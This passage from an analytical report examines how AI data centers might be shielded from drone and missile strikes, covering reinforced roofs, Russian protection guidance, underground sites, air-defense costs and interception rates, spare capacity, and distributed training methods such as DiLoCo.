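A reinforced roof is the most demanding change above ground. A slab of ordinary concrete 40 centimeters thick weighs nearly a ton per square meter. Over one Abilene hall it would weigh about 43,000 tons, far more than a light steel frame can support, so the builder would need a separate structure with its own columns and foundations. If the concrete cost $1,000 per cubic meter in place, the slab for that hall would cost $18 million, and the columns and foundations could well cost more. Even several times that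 sum would be small compared with the value of the hall's contents. The structure is difficult to build over a working hall and much easier to include in the original design.

The Belarusian provider beCloud opened a data center in 2016, before anyone was attacking such sites, with a reinforced-concrete roof and outer walls that are both at least 400 millimeters thick. The walls are made of aerated concrete, a light material full of air bubbles that insulates well but has only a fraction of ordinary concrete's strength. The editor of the Russian trade publication ComNews compares the site's concrete to a bunker's, which is fair for the roof but misleading for the walls.

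The roof would probably stop a small drone and most fragments. It is less certain to stop a Shahed. Even if the slab holds, a blast on the outside can knock concrete off the inner face and onto the servers. A screen above the roof, like those on Ukraine's shelters, would reduce this risk. A missile carrying several hundred kilograms of explosive could break through the roof.

### What Russia's digital ministry recommends

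In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones had attacked five data centers belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the social media company VK, Russia's digital ministry approved guidance on protecting such sites. It covers every data center in the country, whether planned, under construction or in operation, and regardless of who owns it. The Russian business newspaper Kommersant reported its three categories for critical sites:

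- K1: strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more.
- K2: sites that support economically or socially important regional or industry systems, where a disruption could last four hours or more.
- K3: corporate sites whose loss would seriously harm particular organizations but not the state as a whole.

For new K1 sites, the ministry prefers underground halls, rock caverns or bunkers. K2 sites may use solid permanent buildings above ground, and K3 sites may use ordinary buildings. According to the technology news site SecurityLab, planners should also consider a site's distance from the national border, airfields, energy facilities, transport hubs and major highways.

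The ministry wants owners of existing sites to make them less visible from the air and to combine barriers, anti-drone nets, sensors and electronic jamming. It also wants structures to protect the server halls, cooling and power supply from blast and fragments, and owners to keep copies of critical services at distant sites. It is unclear which of these measures will become compulsory, or when.

The categories depend on how quickly a stoppage would disrupt state functions, which suits banks and government databases better than AI. A supercomputer that trains models could be down for weeks without disrupting any of them. Yandex's machines might therefore fall into K3, where an ordinary building is acceptable, although sanctions make them among the hardest computers in Russia to replace.

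Data center companies considered the measures effective but expected prices for their services to rise by about 10 percent before inflation. The headline in the trade publication CNews gives the increase as "up to 10%". The state broadcaster Vesti reported that Roman Chustuzian of the investment firm KAMA FLOW estimated protection would add 5 to 10 percent to construction costs. He considers this minor compared with months of downtime.

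Both numbers are quick guesses made within days of the guidance, and the companies had an interest in preparing customers for higher prices. The dollar amount also depends on what counts as the cost of the site. At Abilene, 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the buildings and utility works would be $0.5 billion to $1 billion, while the same share of the cost of everything on the campus, including the chips, would be $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. Either amount would pay for many concrete shelters, but probably not for moving the halls underground.

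### Data centers in mines, caves and bunkers

The Russian state-controlled telecom operator Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Norilsk Nickel, Vedomosti reported in November. Rostelecom describes burial as the third level of protection, for the most serious threats. The first two are keeping backup copies at a second site and spreading services over several distant sites. Russia's digital ministry said ten days later that it would rather see data centers go underground than abroad, and that it would prepare support for new regional sites by the end of the year, according to Kommersant.

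Underground data centers already exist. The news site ServerNews lists several, including one in a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow, which has heavy airtight doors between compartments. It also lists a cloud site that Oracle planned 50 meters below ground in Israel. In the United States, the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania and cools it with water from an underground lake. The data center in Norway's Lefdal mine uses cold water from a fjord and houses the national supercomputer, which has a few hundred Nvidia AI chips.

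These sites work well for storage and ordinary computing, but an AI campus produces far more heat. Fans would have to move about 45,000 cubic meters of air every second to carry Abilene's 824 megawatts of heat out of a mine, if the air warmed by 15 degrees Celsius. At 10 meters per second, this would need intake shafts with a combined cross-section of about 4,500 square meters, more than half a soccer field, and exhaust shafts of the same total size.

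Water carries heat much better than air. With a temperature rise of 10 degrees, about 20 cubic meters of water per second would be enough, less than half of what a large nuclear reactor on the coast typically takes in. Water could therefore cool a very large underground site this way, but only in places with a lot of cold water. Many of these are on the coast, where missiles from ships and submarines can reach them more easily. Elsewhere, the heat has to go to exposed cooling towers on the surface.

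Power is a similar problem, because the grid lines that reach an underground site run above ground for most of their length. Backup generators could go underground too, but they need air, an exhaust and fuel. Diesel generators supplying Abilene's full 1.2 gigawatts would burn around 7 million liters a day, enough to fill well over 200 tanker trucks. An underground campus might protect its chips very well and still have to shut down soon after losing its grid connection.

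### Would burying a leading AI site be too slow and too costly?

The best-known case against burial is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that rival states could sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country control of vastly superhuman AI, and that burying the data center would not prevent this. It says a deeply buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It also says the site would be difficult to cool and prohibitively hard to expand to ten times as many chips.

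They don't show how they arrived at the cost. Denis Patrikeev of the Russian firm iKS-Consulting gives a much lower estimate in ServerNews. He says a buried data center would cost 30 to 40 percent more than a surface one of the same capacity and reliability, mainly because of excavation, waterproofing and ventilation. The same percentage increase in the cost of Abilene's buildings and utilities would add $3 billion to $4 billion, or about a tenth of the campus's total cost. Even if burial tripled the cost of the buildings and utilities, the whole campus would cost about $51 billion.

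Patrikeev's estimate concerns Rostelecom's plan to protect companies and state bodies from threats such as drones, while the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues concerns burying the world's largest supercomputer deep enough to survive hypersonic missiles. No one has published a detailed cost for that, and the price of excavation depends heavily on the rock and the depth.

Size alone could explain much of their total. At Epoch AI's rate, the 11-gigawatt campus planned in Texas would cost roughly $290 billion above ground. Any project of that size would cost several hundred billion dollars, so we can learn little from their total about the extra cost of burial. Chips make up so much of the total that even expensive tunnels would add only a moderate share.

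The argument about time is stronger. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months, so one that took three to five times as long would take four to nearly seven years. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the record would grow more than twentyfold during the 32 months added at the low end, and a site designed today to be the world's largest would open far behind its competitors.

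An owner could reduce this disadvantage by ordering the chips only when the halls were nearly ready, or by using an existing mine to avoid much of the digging. The record may also grow more slowly in future. But planners have to settle the space, power and cooling years in advance, and those limits are hard to raise later. A longer construction period also gives a rival more time to recruit workers or tamper with equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that hackers and insiders could still attack a buried site after it opened.

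So their argument against burial is convincing for a country that wants to stay ahead in AI with one deeply buried campus. It is much weaker against burying a smaller site as a backup, with enough chips to keep the most important models running after an attack. Such a site doesn't have to be the largest in the world when it opens, and its power and cooling needs could be closer to those of existing underground data centers.

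## How much can air defense at the site stop, and at what cost?

For a few tens of millions of dollars, the owner of an AI campus could probably stop most of the slow drones in a small raid. Large raids, jet-powered drones and missiles are much harder to stop. Ukraine has more practice at air defense than any other country. In October 2026 it shot down 89 percent of Russia's propeller-driven Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). From September to November it stopped 8 percent of ballistic missiles.

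Ukraine achieved this with aircraft, missile batteries, guns, drones and jamming across the whole country. A data center that relied only on its own equipment would do worse.

### The steps of an engagement

First, a sensor, usually radar, has to detect the weapon. Ukraine also has thousands of microphones on masts and poles that pick up the sound of a Shahed's engine. The defenders then track the object to work out its speed and course, and identify it, because it could be a bird, a light aircraft or one of their own interceptors. Someone decides whether to fire, and with what. After the shot, the crew checks whether the weapon is still coming. If it is, and there is time, they fire again.

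Software now handles much of the aiming. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes a Ukrainian machine-gun turret that takes a target's position from radar and finds it with a camera. The software then calculates how far ahead of the drone to aim, and a human operator supervises. Accuracy was hard to achieve because a millimeter of looseness in the moving parts can make bullets miss by tens of meters at a distance.

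The time a crew has to respond depends on how far away its sensors can detect a threat. If a small radar at the site picks up a Shahed at 10 kilometers, the crew has 200 seconds. With a jet-powered drone at 600 kilometers per hour, they have 60 seconds, and with a cruise missile about 45. A regional network can report the Shahed an hour earlier, which gives the crew time to get ready and perhaps to fire more than once.

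### How Ukraine's results changed in 2026

Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Cheap interceptor drones accounted for much of the increase. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*).

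In October Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all types, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. The two interception rates imply that about 3,900 of the Shaheds launched were jet-powered, and that jet-powered models made up more than 1,300 of the roughly 1,600 that Ukraine did not destroy.

Ukraine's interception rates have since partly recovered. In the last full week of November, it shot down 77 percent of the jet drones and neutralized 91 percent of the other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Even so, 255 jet drones got past the defenses that week, compared with about 70 other drones.

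All these figures come from Ukraine's military, which has an interest in reporting good results. They also don't show how many drones hit something. A drone that nobody shoots down may still crash or miss, and one that jamming sends off course counts as neutralized.

The record against ballistic missiles is far worse. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in three months. At a rate of 8%, that implies Russia fired around 325. The rate doesn't measure how often a Patriot missile hits, because many of the Russian missiles probably came down where Ukraine had no suitable battery or no interceptors left.

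### The tools

The reach of each tool in the table is approximate, because it varies with the model and the target.

| Tool | Reach | Cost per shot | Best against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A few km to tens of km | Almost nothing | Drones that need satellite navigation or a radio link | Drones with other guidance |
| Guns | 1.5–4 km | Up to a few thousand dollars | Low, slow drones | Only seconds to fire |
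| Interceptor drones | 10–30 km | $3,000–5,000 | Propeller-driven Shaheds | Too slow for jets |
| Short-range missiles | 5–40 km | About $25,000 to over $1 million | Fast drones, cruise missiles | Price and supply |
| Patriot | Tens of km against ballistic missiles | About $3.9 million | Ballistic missiles | Small stocks |
| Lasers | Up to about 10 km | A few dollars of electricity | Drones, small rockets | Cloud, fog and dust |
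| High-power microwaves | 1–2 km | Electricity | Groups of small drones | Short reach |

**Jamming** drowns out the signals that a drone uses to navigate or to communicate with its pilot. According to CSIS, Ukraine has increasingly relied on it to make Shaheds less accurate, because there are too many to shoot down one by one. At a data center, jamming protects small equipment better than large buildings. A hall at Abilene is about 200 meters across, so a drone that drifts 50 meters off course might miss a transformer but still hit the hall. Jammers can also disrupt the navigation of nearby civilian aircraft.

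A company can sometimes cut the link without jamming. In February 2026 SpaceX began requiring satellite internet terminals to be registered through Ukraine's government. This disconnected the terminals Russian forces had been using, though DroneXL (2026) expects Russia to find a substitute.

**Guns** are cheap to fire. Ukrainian military experts consider the Gepard, a 1970s German armored vehicle with 35-millimeter cannon, the most effective weapon against Shaheds, and each engagement costs a few thousand dollars, according to War on the Rocks. The new Sky Sentinel turrets use a heavy machine gun and cost about $150,000 each. More than 12 guard Kyiv, and UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, said in October that eight more would soon follow in the surrounding region.

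The turrets have shot down jet-powered drones, but the number is uncertain. Ukraine's defense ministry credits the turrets over Kyiv with dozens of drones in a month. It also credited turrets in a separate program for private companies with more than 60 targets, but two weeks earlier it had given that figure for all the private teams together (Vivdych, 2026, *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*).

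A machine-gun turret has a range of about 1.5 kilometers. A Shahed covers that distance in 30 seconds and a jet drone flying at 600 kilometers per hour covers it in nine, so the turret has time for one target, or a few at most. The Ukrainian defense specialist Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told NV in *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that turrets hit jet drones on their final approach. By then the drone is close to its target, and the wreckage, possibly with a live warhead, may land on a data center roof that covers eleven acres. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that by mid-2025 some Shaheds were also flying at 2,800 meters, where mobile gun crews couldn't reach them until the drones dived.

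**Interceptor drones** are small, fast aircraft that ram a drone or explode beside it. They cost up to $3,000 on average, according to a defense ministry adviser cited in NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). Just Security reports that they made 70 percent of Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026. An Air Force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine the same month that they were shooting down one in three enemy drones nationwide.

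The national totals are hard to reconcile with this. Harasym and colleagues report that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched about 7,000 attack drones in an average month, and a third of those would have come to well over 3,500 by then. The interceptors almost certainly work, but their exact share is uncertain.

Most of these interceptor drones fly at around 300 kilometers per hour, fast enough to catch a Shahed but not a jet. Ukrainian manufacturers are now refining faster models. Many interceptors also need a pilot for each target, so defenders can run short of trained pilots before they run short of interceptors.

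**Short-range missiles** can intercept faster targets. The American-Norwegian system NASAMS can fire a missile that costs slightly over $1 million, according to CSIS. Laser-guided rockets, which American fighter jets have used against drones since 2025, cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each but have a much shorter range when fired from the ground.

These missiles are the main ground-based defense against cruise missiles, though the published record is incomplete. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 34 large cruise missiles and 143 Banderols, a smaller type, as intercepted. It omits how many Russia launched and which weapons stopped them.

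Patriot is the main American system for stopping ballistic missiles near their targets. In the Gulf, Patriot and the longer-range THAAD system have largely succeeded against Iran. Early in the war, the United Arab Emirates said it had faced more than 800 drones and nearly 200 ballistic missiles, according to EnterpriseAM. Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* describes high interception rates across the region. Drones still hit two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE. The country's defense reportedly cost about $1 billion a day, according to ORF Middle East.

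**Lasers** heat a drone until part of it fails. Israel shot down dozens of Hezbollah drones with early models in 2024, and its military received the first full-power Iron Beam system in December 2025. A 100-kilowatt laser needs a few hundred kilowatts of electricity, which is negligible for a 1.2-gigawatt campus. But the laser has to hold its beam on one target for several seconds, and it works poorly in fog or low cloud.

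**High-power microwaves** burn out or disrupt a drone's electronics, and one pulse can affect many drones at once. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones simultaneously with its Leonidas system. The US Army paid $66 million for its first four Leonidas systems. Microwaves may become the best option against small drones launched just outside the fence, but the public evidence for them comes mainly from tests. An owner would also have to make sure the pulses didn't disturb the data center's own equipment.

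### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose each shot succeeds with probability *p*, and the defenders fire *s* shots at each of *n* drones. All the shots at one drone miss with probability (1 − p)^s, so the chance of stopping that drone is 1 − (1 − p)^s. The chance of stopping every one is

[1 − (1 − p)^s]^n

The table shows the results if 80 percent of shots succeed.

| Drones | Shots at each | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through | Total shots |
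|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11% | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 66% | 0.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | Practically zero | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | Under 2% | 4 | 200 |
| 100 | 3 | 45% | 0.8 | 300 |

Firing two shots at each drone is a fairly good defense against ten drones. Against a hundred, it stops 96 percent on average, so some will almost certainly get through.

A crew with time to assess each shot would use less ammunition. If it fires a second time only after a miss, 100 drones take 120 shots on average instead of 200, and the same number get through. Allowing a third attempt raises the average only to 124. Early warning gives the crew that time, so it can be worth more than additional interceptors.

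An 80 percent success rate is probably too high for a single interceptor drone. *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting “Shaheds”*, from razomua.media, puts the price of an interceptor at $3,000 to $5,000 and reports that President Zelensky said Ukraine spends about $10,000 to destroy each Shahed. If all of that goes to interceptors, Ukraine uses two or three per Shahed destroyed, so 30 to 50 percent of interceptors succeed. At 40 percent, a defender would need about six interceptors per attacking drone to match the 96 percent in the example.

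The formula treats every shot as independent, but fog, a broken radar or an unfamiliar type of drone can spoil all the shots on the same night. Suppose a defense succeeds with 89 percent of its shots on nine nights out of ten, and with none on the tenth. Its average is still 80 percent. With two shots at each of 100 drones, about one drone would get through on an ordinary night, but all 100 would on the bad one. Across all ten nights, an average of eleven would get through, compared with the four that the formula gives.

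The number of shots per drone also falls as the raid grows. If a turret needs ten seconds per target and Shaheds are within its range for 30 seconds, it can engage three that arrive together but not a fourth.

Decoys waste a defender's shots. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). A crew that can't tell the two apart would spend about 40 percent of its shots on decoys.

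### Why stocks run out

American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in the first five weeks of the war with Iran, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). From 2015 to 2024, the Pentagon bought an average of nearly 270 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest type of Patriot missile, a year, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. At that rate, 1,700 missiles equal more than six years of American purchases.

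By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). The CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park warned that commanders may have to take more risks in deciding which incoming weapons not to shoot at. The analysts see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

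A replacement PAC-3 MSE interceptor takes about three and a half years to deliver, according to CSIS figures in the Small Wars Journal. In August, the Pentagon reached agreements to triple production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Even at that rate, replacing 1,700 would take ten months. Lockheed Martin also announced a cheaper Patriot interceptor in July (Sampson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin announces cheaper Patriot interceptor missile*).

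Cheap interceptors are much easier to replace. Ukraine was making 1,500 interceptor drones a day in January 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, though Just Security puts output at up to 1,000. DroneXL put Russia's capacity in March at 404 Shaheds a day, with a goal of 1,000 by the end of the year. Against slow drones, Ukraine can therefore make two or three interceptors for each Shahed, about what it needs by Zelensky's figure, but it has no similar margin against jets or ballistic missiles.

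### What a shot costs and what it saves

Stopping a $35,000 Shahed with interceptor drones costs about $10,000, a cost-exchange ratio (defender's cost divided by attacker's) of about 0.3. Using one Patriot missile against the same slow drone raises the ratio to 111. Jet-powered drones cost $100,000 to $200,000, according to Ukrainian experts, which lowers the Patriot's ratio to between 20 and 40. Against a ballistic missile, one Patriot shot costs about as much as the target.

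But the ratio doesn't include the value of what the shot protects. If a $3.9 million Patriot missile has an 80 percent chance of stopping a Shahed drone, it is worth firing whenever the drone would otherwise do more than $4.9 million in damage. That is about an eighth of one percent of the value of an Abilene building with its contents, so on these numbers the shot is easy to justify if the drone is heading for a full hall.

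This is right for a single shot, but it leaves out the missile's other uses. With fewer than 830 left in July, using one on a drone could mean having none for a ballistic missile a week later. A scarce interceptor is worth more to the defender than its purchase price, so commanders have good reason to keep Patriots for targets that nothing else can stop, even when the data center under attack is worth billions.

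Active defense can make hits on a data center much rarer, but it is unlikely to make each hit cost the attacker more than the damage it does. Russia has often lost more than 75 percent of its drones and kept launching them. CSIS calculated that Russia spent about $350,000 on Shaheds, or around ten drones, for each target it struck, compared with about $1 million for its most cost-effective missile. If the defenders stopped 99 percent of Shaheds, each one that got through would cost the attacker about $3.5 million. Damage equal to one percent of an Abilene building's value would still be eleven times that amount. This is one reason to combine active defense with the walls and fire compartments that limit the damage from each hit.

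### The guns at Yandex's sites

Yandex's data centers had some defenses in October. Videos of the attacks show people or automatic turrets firing small arms at the drones, according to Meduza (2026). Officials and the military had also discussed protection with companies before the strikes. Russian pro-war channels nevertheless accused Yandex of inaction and even sabotage.

The guns did not protect the sites. At Sasovo, satellite images suggest that the wing housing the data center burned down completely, which is hard to reconcile with Yandex's later statement that its supercomputers were unharmed.

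Meduza rejects the accusations against Yandex, arguing that defenses at individual factories, warehouses and data centers cannot repel massed strikes, and that Russia lacks the resources for a layered anti-drone defense outside Moscow. The three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit were all outside the Moscow region.

The attacks alone are limited evidence for this. Neither side has published how many drones flew at each site or how many the gunners shot down, and small arms are among the weakest defenses against drones. A site with radar, turrets and interceptor drones might have done better.

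But the arithmetic supports Meduza. Suppose 100 slow drones head for one campus, which can fire two shots at each drone, and each shot has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. On its own, the campus has less than a 2 percent chance of stopping all 100. If a regional defense first stops 90 percent of them, as Ukraine's roughly does with slow drones, the same equipment at the campus has a 66 percent chance of stopping the remaining ten.

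In June 2025, Iran launched about 1,000 drones at Israel, which says it stopped more than 99 percent of them. Fighter aircraft shot down many of the drones long before they came near a target, which no data center owner could do alone.

Ukrainian companies that defend their own sites do so under military command, as part of the national air defense system. Nearly 100 firms had joined this program by mid-October, and their teams had destroyed more than 60 aerial targets since the spring, according to the Ukrainian legal weekly *Zakon i Biznes* (2026). That is very few compared with the 63,000 attack drones Russia launched in the first nine months of the year, though most of those never came near a participating company. The program hasn't published how many drones got past its teams, so their success rate is unknown.

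One participant is the delivery company Nova Poshta. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Delivery Giant Built Its Own Air Defense*, co-owner Vyacheslav Klymov says the company has shot down Shaheds but won't say how many. He also says employees put out a significant share of the fires from attacks before state firefighters arrive. At a data center, where fire and smoke can do more damage than the warhead, a trained fire crew might be as useful as another air defense gun.

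### Covering one campus, and then twenty

The estimate below assumes that the site is the size of the one in Abilene and that the owner, or someone acting for the owner, may legally fire. Where possible, it uses the Ukrainian and American prices given earlier.

The developers of Sky Sentinel think that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Twenty would cost $3 million, and 1,000 interceptor drones another $3 million. Radars, cameras and software are harder to price, but $10 million to $20 million seems reasonable. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so a dozen posts need 60. At $150,000 per person, staffing would cost $9 million a year. The total for the first year would be $25 million to $35 million, or about a tenth of a percent of what the Abilene campus cost.

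A dozen posts could probably handle ten or twenty slow drones arriving together, but not a hundred. Wages and equipment may cost several times as much as in Ukraine, where prices reflect wartime mass production.

Missile defense is much more expensive. In 2022, the United States ordered six NASAMS batteries for Ukraine at about $200 million each, including support. The radar and launchers of a Patriot battery cost around $400 million at 2022 prices. Forty interceptors, enough for two shots at each of 20 ballistic missiles, add $156 million.

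| Protection against | Equipment | One campus | Twenty campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drones | 20 turrets, 1,000 interceptor drones, sensors, crews for a year | $25–35 million | $0.5–0.7 billion |
| Cruise missiles and fast drones | One NASAMS battery | About $200 million | About $4 billion |
| Ballistic missiles | One Patriot battery with 40 interceptors | About $560 million | About $11 billion |

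All three layers would cost nearly $800 million per campus, not counting missile crews and maintenance. That is about 2.5 percent of the cost of the Abilene campus, so the owners of the largest sites could afford it. Equipping twenty campuses would cost around $16 billion.

The supply of missiles would be the obstacle. Twenty campuses with 40 Patriot interceptors each would need 800, about as many as the United States had left in July. Defending them would also take about a third of the US Army's Patriot batteries, most of which would guard data centers that were never attacked. Supply would not limit the drone layer, because Ukraine could make 20,000 interceptor drones in two or three weeks at the rates reported early in the year.

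## Can spare capacity and spread-out sites replace protection?

Spare capacity and distant copies can protect data and online services well, as long as one attacker can't reach all the sites. A developer can copy a model to another continent in minutes, for example. Protecting AI chips this way is much more expensive, because a spare set costs as much as the set it would replace. New methods can keep a training run going after it loses a site, but so far only on a small scale.

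### How cloud companies plan for failure

The availability zones of a cloud region have separate power and cooling but stand fairly close together. AWS keeps the zones in a region within about 100 kilometers of each other. At that distance, a signal's round trip through fiber takes about a millisecond, so a program can save each change in several zones before confirming it to the user. Copies on another continent usually lag by seconds or minutes, and Christian points out that customers have to arrange those copies themselves.

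Companies also hold drills. Yandex regularly switched off one of its six data centers and moved the work to the other five, according to a BBC report cited by Meduza.

This kind of planning works well when failures are independent. Suppose each of three zones is down one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. At least two would be down on the same day about three days in a million (3 × 0.001²), or once in 900 years. A flood or a software error can affect several zones, so engineers try to separate them enough to prevent this. But an attacker who has hit one zone has the same reasons to hit the next, and probably the weapons to do it. If half of the attacks that disable one zone go on to disable a second, losing at least two zones is half as likely as losing at least one.

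### Why the plans failed in 2026

AWS lost its second zone in the UAE about 18 hours after the first, going by the times in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). The zones' separate power supplies did not help because Iran was attacking both. Planners had little experience with such attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center failures, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size.

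AWS told customers to move their work out of the Middle East, but Christian explains that many banks, hospitals and government agencies are legally required to keep their data inside the country. They could reduce the risk by using a second cloud company in the same country, but its sites might be within range of the same drones. Christian expects governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad.

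Yandex's drills were much easier than the October strikes, which stopped two of its sites and part of a third within four days. After a drill, engineers could switch the site back on, and the data stored there was never in danger. An attack can destroy the only copy of a file, and spare servers elsewhere can't restore it. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, according to Meduza.

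After the third strike, Yandex advised customers to rent backup capacity from three competitors, including VK. Ukraine attacked a VK data center later that month. Yandex has opened new zones at secret locations in several Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Secrecy may work for ordinary buildings but would not work for a campus as large as the one in Abilene.

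ServerNews reported that all of Sberbank's systems kept working normally after drones attacked its data center in the Saratov region. That may be because the bank had enough spare capacity elsewhere, or because the drones did little damage.

### How much spare capacity is enough?

Suppose a company has *n* equal sites and wants to keep all its work going after losing *k* of them. The remaining *n* − *k* sites have to carry the full load, so the company needs extra capacity equal to *k* / (*n* − *k*) of that load. The table shows the extra capacity and its cost for six sites that together carry a one-gigawatt load, using Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

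| Sites the company can lose | How full each site can normally be | Extra capacity | Cost of the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 20% | $7.6 billion |
| Two | 67% | 50% | $19 billion |
| Three | 50% | 100% | $38 billion |

A company that has planned to lose one site and then loses three can carry only 60 percent of its work. This figure doesn't measure Yandex's shortfall, because its sites are not equal and one of the three was only partly damaged. But it suggests why a company that had passed its drills could run out of capacity so quickly.

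Protection looks cheap compared with these costs. All three layers of air defense from the previous section would cost about $4.8 billion for six campuses, and the layer against slow drones alone would cost about $0.2 billion. Protection could also save about $30 billion in spare capacity. If a raid stopped only one site instead of three because of guns and walls, a company would need 20 percent extra capacity instead of 100 percent. But nobody can guarantee that result, and spare capacity also helps after an earthquake or a transformer failure.

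The more sites a company has, the less spare capacity it needs to cover the loss of a few. With 20 equal sites, it could survive the loss of three with 18 percent extra capacity. But an attacker with cheap drones may be able to hit more than three. Ukraine attacked about half of Russia's major refineries within a month.

An AI company can use its spare capacity for experiments or training, which can wait, and switch it to serving users after an attack. If half of its chips train models and the other half serve users, the company could lose three of six sites and still answer every request, provided that both kinds of work can run on the same chips. But its training would stop, which might be enough for a rival trying to slow its progress.

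### A model can be copied, but its chips can't

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training. It contains the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned so far, and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts them. In a common format, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can copy it to another site in about five minutes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about three hours.

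If a site is destroyed, the training run loses all progress since the last checkpoint copied to another site. At Abilene, where the hardware depreciates by about $12 million a day, losing six hours of work would waste about $3 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of the campus. A checkpoint stored only in the same building could be destroyed along with the chips, so developers need at least one distant copy. Each extra copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model from, which is a reason to keep a few well-guarded copies rather than dozens.

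The developer then needs other chips to continue the run, and no company is likely to have as many idle chips as there are at Abilene. The developer would have to take chips from other work, or continue with fewer and finish later. Even chips that survive a strike may stay offline for weeks, as Yandex's supercomputers did, according to the company.

### Training across distant sites

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites from the start. Ordinary training exchanges results after every step, so the sites need very fast links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates what this would take for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

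Each step would take about five seconds, so the sites would have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second to lengthen a 100-day run by no more than five days. A signal can cross the network in 24 milliseconds. Moving the data is harder, because it would require links of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

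This design is hypothetical, but companies have built smaller versions. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft laid about 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year.

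Spreading a run in this way limits how many chips an attacker can destroy at once. The largest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would have 8 percent of the power. But every site waits for the others at each step, so the loss of one would stop the whole run until engineers restarted it from a checkpoint. Thousands of kilometers of cable also give saboteurs more places to interrupt the run.

A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, loosens the connection between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps before sharing anything. If the shared model was θ and site *m* has changed its copy to θₘ, the system averages the changes over all *M* sites:

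Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

It then uses Δ to update the shared model, and the sites continue from there. Sharing once every *H* steps instead of at every step cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*. In the original version, though, the sites still have to wait for each other whenever they share.

In April 2026, Google removed the need for working groups of chips to wait for groups that aren't ready. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups are ready and leaves out the rest. A group that returns after a failure copies the current state and rejoins. With eight equal groups, losing one for good would leave seven eighths of the chips working, and a run with 40 days left would finish about six days late.

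*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same links. In tests, it also continued after the loss of entire groups of chips.

The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its computing time on useful work. For ordinary training, the figure was 58 percent if it could drop the failed chips and continue, and 27 percent if it couldn't.

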